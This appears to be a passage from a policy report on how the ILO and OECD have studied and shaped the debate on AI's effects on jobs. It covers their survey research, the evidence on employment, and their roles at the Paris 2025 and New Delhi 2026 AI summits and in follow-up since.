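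The 2022 surveys included relatively few people under algorithmic management, so the OECD followed them with a survey on that subject. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The tools were already common in most of these countries. Managers often thought that the software improved their decisions, but they were also concerned about unclear accountability, logic that was hard to follow, and inadequate protection of workers' health. These concerns are striking because managers use the tools and have less reason than their staff to complain. The OECD has also surveyed small and medium-sized firms about generative AI, which emerged too late for the 2022 surveys to cover.

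### Collective bargaining and policy

The Outlook also contains the OECD's main case for involving unions. In *Social dialogue and collective bargaining in the age of artificial intelligence*, Cazes (2023) found that European workplaces with some form of worker representation tended to have better working conditions after adopting technologies that include AI. In the seven-country survey, workers also reported better performance and conditions where employers had consulted them or their representatives.

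Cazes's data come from a single point in time, so they cannot prove that consultation caused the better results. Well-run firms may be more likely both to consult their staff and to treat them well. Consultation is also difficult in practice. Between 1985 and 2019, average union membership in OECD countries fell from 33 to 16 per cent of employees, and the share covered by a collective agreement fell from 46 to 32 per cent. Unions and employers had signed only a few agreements on AI, and both sides lacked expertise in it. Vendors may also withhold information about how a system works, leaving an employer unable to explain it to the union.

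Cazes reports answers from 14 union confederations and six employers' confederations. Unions most often named ethical problems, rather than job losses, as the main threat, while employers worried most about skills. The group was small and probably weighted towards organisations already active on AI, but its answers help explain why so much of the OECD's policy work concerns surveillance, discrimination and accountability.

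The OECD's 2024 policy paper found that most governments recognised the need for training but few had concrete plans to provide it. Its *Recent policy developments on AI in the labour market* (2026) reviewed measures in the G7 countries, the European Union and several Latin American economies. It found that policies aimed specifically at AI had developed furthest on skills and on helping firms adopt the technology. Measures on privacy, transparency and accountability were still emerging, and governments mostly relied on existing labour market policies. Existing policies can work where the law is broad enough, as with bans on discrimination, but the 2024 paper warned that courts had decided few relevant cases and that workers may struggle to challenge a decision when they can't see how it was made. The OECD is now planning a Recommendation on AI in the labour market.

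### Has AI reduced employment?

In 2023 Green found little evidence that AI had reduced employment. Economic theory does not settle the question, because AI can affect employment in several ways at once. If a warehouse installs shelves that move to the worker, it needs fewer people to collect goods. But lower costs may bring in more orders, which would mean more work for packers and forklift drivers. Someone also has to maintain the shelves. The effect on total employment depends on whether these gains outweigh the losses.

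The studies that Green reviewed found no significant fall in total employment. However, most of their data ended by 2018, when few firms used AI. A census survey found that only 3.2 per cent of American businesses did so between 2016 and 2018. There were already signs of change in hiring, as American firms with more exposure to AI advertised fewer jobs that did not require AI skills. Green also found that firms preferred to reduce staff gradually, by not replacing people who retired or resigned. A Canadian maker of car parts, for example, used AI to cut metal moulds and managed the resulting job losses through planned retirements. Green therefore warned that any losses might take time to appear.

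By 2026 researchers could test this with several years of data on generative AI. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. In France, *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that there was no discernible fall in the total number of employees.

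Both results are consistent with the OECD's 2023 finding and with Green's explanation of it. When a firm stops replacing people who leave, it keeps its current staff, so the effect falls first on people looking for their first job and may not show up in total employment for years. Statistics Canada's results are a reason for caution about blaming AI. The agency found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak market for young workers can therefore look like an effect of AI when researchers examine only the exposed occupations.

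## What did the two organisations do at the Paris and New Delhi summits, and what came of it?

France and India both put work on their summit agendas. In Paris, the labour ministry took charge of the subject and gave the ILO and the OECD prominent places. In New Delhi, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology was in charge and treated work mainly as a question of skills.

### The labour conference in Paris

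The future of work had its own track at the AI Action Summit of 10–11 February 2025, and the French labour ministry held a one-day conference on it on 10 February. According to the ministry's programme, *AI & the World of Work* (2025), Janine Berg of the ILO spoke in the session on working conditions, and Stefano Scarpetta, the OECD's director for employment, presented the OECD's survey of employers on algorithmic management. In the afternoon, Gilbert Houngbo, the ILO's Director-General, joined a panel with the French labour minister, the head of the International Organisation of Employers and Eric Manzi of the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC). Union and employer representatives then had more than an hour to debate AI among themselves.

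Governments, employers and workers all had speakers, as they would at the ILO. But the ministry was the host, and the two organisations were guests who brought their own research.

British officials presented a poll of workers in 13 countries. The conference slides, the French Ministry of Labour's *Conférence internationale* (2025), show that 72 per cent of respondents who already used AI in their work, or expected to within a year, thought it was likely to improve their experience at work. The figure leaves out other workers, many of whom had the least reason to be hopeful.

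Scoop's *AI Action Summit* set out the demands of the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC), which included a binding ILO convention on platform work. ILO delegates adopted one sixteen months later, but the Paris summit had little to do with it, because the subject was already due to come before the ILO's June 2025 Conference.

### Houngbo's forecast

Houngbo also spoke that day at the Grand Palais, the summit's main venue. Dawn's *Paris summit grapples with real-world impact of AI* (2025) reported him as saying that millions of jobs would go but AI would create many more, and that he was "not too much worried" about massive job losses. He was more concerned that the new jobs might pay less and offer less protection, as much gig work does. He also warned that automating clerical work, much of which is done by women, could widen the gender pay gap. The ILO's press release said that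 he drew on ILO data for his view that AI would have a net positive effect on employment.

The ILO's exposure studies cannot support that forecast, because they do not estimate how many jobs AI will create. The 427 million jobs with augmentation potential in the 2023 study, the only one published when Houngbo spoke, are jobs that already exist. Houngbo may still be right, but he based his forecast on his reading of current trends, which he called "quite positive".

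His point about women has better support, because the 2023 study found automation potential in a larger share of women's jobs than of men's. But he also said that AI was already replacing people in clerical jobs, which exposure scores cannot show.

Houngbo sounded less confident in his report to the ILO's 2026 Conference. He wrote that he did not dismiss the concerns of people who predict a future in which work becomes the exception.

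### What governments signed in Paris

The final declaration, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists six priorities, including AI that "positively shapes the future of work and labour markets". Its only specific action on jobs is a network of observatories, and governments took on no duty to protect workers. They hoped the network would help them anticipate AI's effects on workplaces, training and education, and use AI to improve productivity, skills, working conditions and social dialogue.

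Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. This made little difference to Britain's work on jobs. Its officials had presented their plans for the network at the labour ministry on the summit's first day, and they still took part in the network a year later.

### The Network of Observatories and the labs

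The network's full name is the Collaborative Network of AI Observatories on the Future of Work. An observatory here is an office or research group that monitors how AI affects jobs and workplaces. Kumar (2026), in *AI@Work Labs*, describes the network as a voluntary platform for publicly funded observatories, companies and non-profit organisations to share what they know. It is meant to help them cooperate, make their methods more comparable and reduce the digital divide. Comparable methods would be useful because readers easily confuse the ILO's and the OECD's own figures.

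The ILO and the OECD operate the network. Fredrickson, in *Science, Technology and Innovation in the age of AI*, describes a slightly larger role for the ILO, which she says "co-leads" the network with the OECD and the French government. Neither account says who first proposed it. The ILO itself created the separate Observatory on AI and Work in the Digital Economy, which was already running when the Paris summit opened.

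France's labour ministry held a follow-up conference on 11 February 2026. According to the ministry's programme, *AI & the World of Work* (2026), Sher Verick of the ILO was to report on the network's first year in a session chaired by Angelica Salvi del Pero of the OECD. Officials from Germany, Britain, Italy and Brazil and researchers from France were then to present their observatories' findings. The OECD was also to present a new study on generative AI in small and medium-sized firms, and the ILO one on AI in personnel management.

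The programme lists the titles of the talks but not their content. No published version of Verick's report has been found, nor has any joint study by the network. The available evidence shows that the network was still active after a year and that at least five countries were taking part, but not whether their methods had become any more alike.

The AI@Work Labs are a smaller group within the network. Inria, the French computing institute that hosts one of GPAI's three expert support centres, coordinates them. There are five founding labs:

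- LaborIA in France, which Inria and the labour ministry run together
- the Institute for the Future of Work in Britain
- Obvia in Quebec, a research network on the social effects of digital technology
- the AI Institute of LNCC in Brazil
- the AI Social Impact Lab in Poland, part of NASK, the institute that worked with the ILO on its 2025 index

The labs study how particular workplaces use AI, paying special attention to employees who are not managers. Kumar contrasts this with the observatories, which work mainly with statistics. The two approaches could complement each other. For instance, an exposure score can identify payroll clerks as vulnerable, but someone has to visit a payroll office to find out whether the clerks have lost their jobs, changed their duties or simply started working faster.

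*AI@Work Labs* came out the day before the 2026 conference. It is largely a literature review and a survey of the five labs about their own interests, so it is closer to a research plan than to findings about workers. Its account of the group's origins is also confused. Kumar writes that all five labs had been involved since February 2024, a year before the summit, but also that the Polish lab opened in early 2025. Neither the OECD's nor GPAI's members approved the report.

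### The companies' pledge

The French Ministry of Labour also asked companies to sign its *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025), which commits them to six objectives: social dialogue, investment in skills, health and safety, non-discrimination, privacy, and productivity that benefits everyone. In its more demanding provisions, companies agree to involve worker representatives in decisions to adopt AI, including through collective bargaining, and to require their AI suppliers to respect labour standards, including living wages, for the people who label data.

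The arrangements for checking progress are much weaker. An international working group was to propose a short list of indicators by September 2025. Companies would then assess themselves, and their results "can be consolidated" for the 2026 G7 summit in France. The version on the ministry's website has a placeholder where the first signatories' logos should be.

There is no sign that the working group delivered the indicators, or that anyone presented collective results when the G7 met at Évian in June 2026. Companies including Schneider Electric, the energy company EDF and a small biscuit maker spoke at the February 2026 conference. But the programme lists their talks as testimonials, and companies' accounts of their own good practice are no substitute for a measure that applies to all the signatories. The programme has no item on indicators or on progress under the pledge.

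### The missing OECD Recommendation

The pledge also refers to an OECD Recommendation on AI in the labour market, which ministers were due to adopt at their 2025 meeting. The Recommendation was the OECD's own project and would have mattered more than the pledge because it would have committed governments politically. The OECD's existing Recommendation on AI deals with work only in general terms.

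The ministers did not adopt it in 2025, but the OECD still described it as planned in 2026. According to TUAC, the unions' advisory committee at the OECD, unions at the 2026 ministerial meeting were still asking the OECD to set international standards on AI and give countries concrete guidance.

Neither the OECD nor TUAC has publicly explained the delay. OECD decisions normally need the agreement of all members, so a single government could have held the text up, but there is no published evidence that one did.

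### Work on the New Delhi agenda

India organised its summit around seven working groups and co-chaired each with other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. The human capital group, which covered work, met in Guwahati, Assam, on 5–6 January 2026 to discuss education reform, changes in the workforce and inclusive use of AI. The organisers described the participants as senior policymakers, academics, industry experts and practitioners in the Press Information Bureau's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), IndiaAI, Government of Assam* (2026).

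The Indian government was optimistic about jobs. Its briefing paper for the summit, the Press Information Bureau's *AI@Work* (2026), acknowledges that people elsewhere often see AI as a threat to employment but calls it a "unique opportunity" for India. It cites a rise in the share of South Asian job advertisements that ask for AI skills, from 2.9 to 6.5 per cent between January 2023 and March 2025. That rise shows strong demand for a fairly small group of specialists, most of them well paid and in cities, but is little guide to the prospects of clerks or call-centre staff. S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior official, nevertheless told the summit that AI would create many more roles and that it should not expect "a massive negative impact", as People Matters' *AI Impact Summit* reported. Houngbo had made much the same forecast in Paris.

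The session closest to the two organisations' research, titled "Global Dialogue on AI Usage – Data for Labour Market Resilience", took place on 17 February. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher, opened it by calling for international coordination. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, argued that countries needed strong social protection as well as retraining. Hector de Revoire of Microsoft pointed out that most of the evidence on AI and employment comes from a few countries, above all the United States, and that many others have no data. The panel also discussed early signs of pressure on young workers in exposed jobs. New Kerala's *AI Era Demands Skills & Social Protection for Job Market Resilience* (2026) quotes three speakers and mentions Bengio's opening remarks, but does not quote or mention anyone from the ILO or the OECD.

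The ILO's clearest contribution was the Equitable AI Transition Playbook, a guide to protecting workers' rights as industries adopt AI. *Mann ki Baat* (2026), a booklet from the Indian government's Central Bureau of Communication, says the ILO was a partner in developing it. The ILO worked on the playbook with the host, while the OECD had more of a programme of its own. Besides Secretary-General Mathias Cormann's speech, *Revisit the OECD.AI Observatory's activities at the India AI Impact Summit 2026* lists a closed meeting of GPAI ministers and three public events that the OECD co-hosted, on transparency, open-source safety tools and food systems. None of these was about jobs. The OECD's preview of the summit, *Turning AI ambition into action*, did include how to develop AI skills on a large scale among the questions the summit might help governments answer.

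### What governments and companies agreed in New Delhi

The New Delhi declaration is narrower on work than the Paris one. In the text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), the section on human capital covers only skills: AI literacy, vocational training, training for public officials and workforce programmes. Governments "take note" of voluntary principles for reskilling and of a playbook on AI workforce development. They don't mention job losses, working conditions or social dialogue, or name the ILO's playbook.

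More governments endorsed the New Delhi text than the Paris one, however. The list has 90 countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, plus the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Neither the ILO nor the OECD is on it. A text that requires so little on labour is easier to sign, although the US and UK may have had other reasons for refusing in Paris and agreeing in New Delhi.

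AI companies made a more useful promise. On 19 February a group including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Indian firms such as Sarvam AI announced two voluntary pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. Under the first, companies will publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, so that policymakers and researchers can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity, as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported. The second concerns testing AI in more languages.

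Such data would let researchers compare exposure with actual use, as the ILO has done with figures from Anthropic in its study of South-East Asia. But usage data show only which tasks people give to an AI system. Researchers would have to combine them with employment records to learn whether an employer then hired fewer staff, and many of the countries de Revoire had in mind don't collect those records in enough detail.

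### Criticism of the summit and of the OECD's guidance

The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a research organisation, argued in *India AI Summit* (2026) that labour displacement, poor conditions for data workers and several other harms were "either marginal or absent" from the summit's more than 500 sessions. It also complained that debates about job losses concentrate on white-collar professionals and neglect migrant and informal workers, who have little access to retraining.

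"Marginal" seems a fair description of job losses at the summit, since the subject took up a handful of sessions among hundreds and does not appear in the declaration, but "absent" is too strong. Besides the session on usage data, there was a panel on 20 February at which Sabina Dewan, a labour market researcher, cited Indian firms' reports of time savings of 30 to 40 per cent and warned that societies could not wait for clearer evidence before acting, according to Digital Watch's *AI for Social Empowerment*.

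The OECD used the summit to release its Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI, which explains how companies that develop or use AI should look for harms and deal with them. It builds on the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises, which set out what governments expect of companies at home and abroad. According to the guidance's foreword (OECD, 2026), an expert group of more than 100 people, including workers' representatives, did the preparatory work, and TUAC and its business counterpart, BIAC, commented on drafts.

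TUAC had supported the project from the start but disliked the result. In TUAC's *'Risk-agnostic' approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, general secretary Veronica Nilsson objected that the guidance sets out a general procedure without discussing particular risks. She wrote that it omits the dangers of AI in the workplace and fails to stress that companies must respect the ILO's declaration on fundamental rights at work. It also limits workers and other affected groups to being informed and consulted, and does not mention collective bargaining.

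The OECD does not seem to have replied publicly to Nilsson, but others have made a case for the guidance. AusNCP, Australia's contact point for the OECD guidelines, argues in *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that it gives firms working in several countries one framework compatible with different national laws. IHRB called it a welcome practical tool, particularly if the OECD keeps adding real examples. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, says in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the failure to name the risks is a serious gap but the text is still useful.

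A general procedure won't become outdated whenever a new kind of AI appears, but a company can only follow it well if it already knows which risks to look for. An employer that buys scheduling software may check it for data breaches and never ask whether it makes shifts unpredictable. Nilsson's complaint is stronger because managers had already named specific concerns in the OECD's own survey on algorithmic management.

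### Since February 2026

The ILO has done more than the OECD to follow up the summits' discussions of work. On 2 March 2026 it held a webinar on what had happened between the Paris and New Delhi summits, with French government delegate Anousheh Karvar and Evelyn Astor of the ITUC. The ILO's announcement, *AI and the World of Work*, presents the webinar as part of an effort to keep governments, employers and unions talking between summits.

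In April, government, employer and worker representatives met at the ILO for five days and adopted its first joint conclusions on AI in manufacturing. The idea for the meeting came from IndustriALL, the sector's global union federation, not from a summit. The conclusions were due to go to the ILO's Governing Body in November 2026. For the G7 summit in June, Houngbo's *Ensuring decent work in the age of artificial intelligence* asked the member countries for policies on skills, job quality and working conditions that follow international labour standards.

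In following up on the New Delhi summit, the OECD has mostly continued work it had already begun. It reviewed national policies on AI in the labour market and planned to launch an online tool in mid-2026 to help companies compare its due diligence guidance with national frameworks.

Switzerland will hold the 2027 summit in Geneva, where the ILO has its headquarters. IHRB welcomed the choice because the city's UN bodies could bring expertise on human and labour rights into the debate. Houngbo wants the summit to deal with work but has not yet said publicly what governments should agree there. The OECD has not announced a proposal on the subject either.
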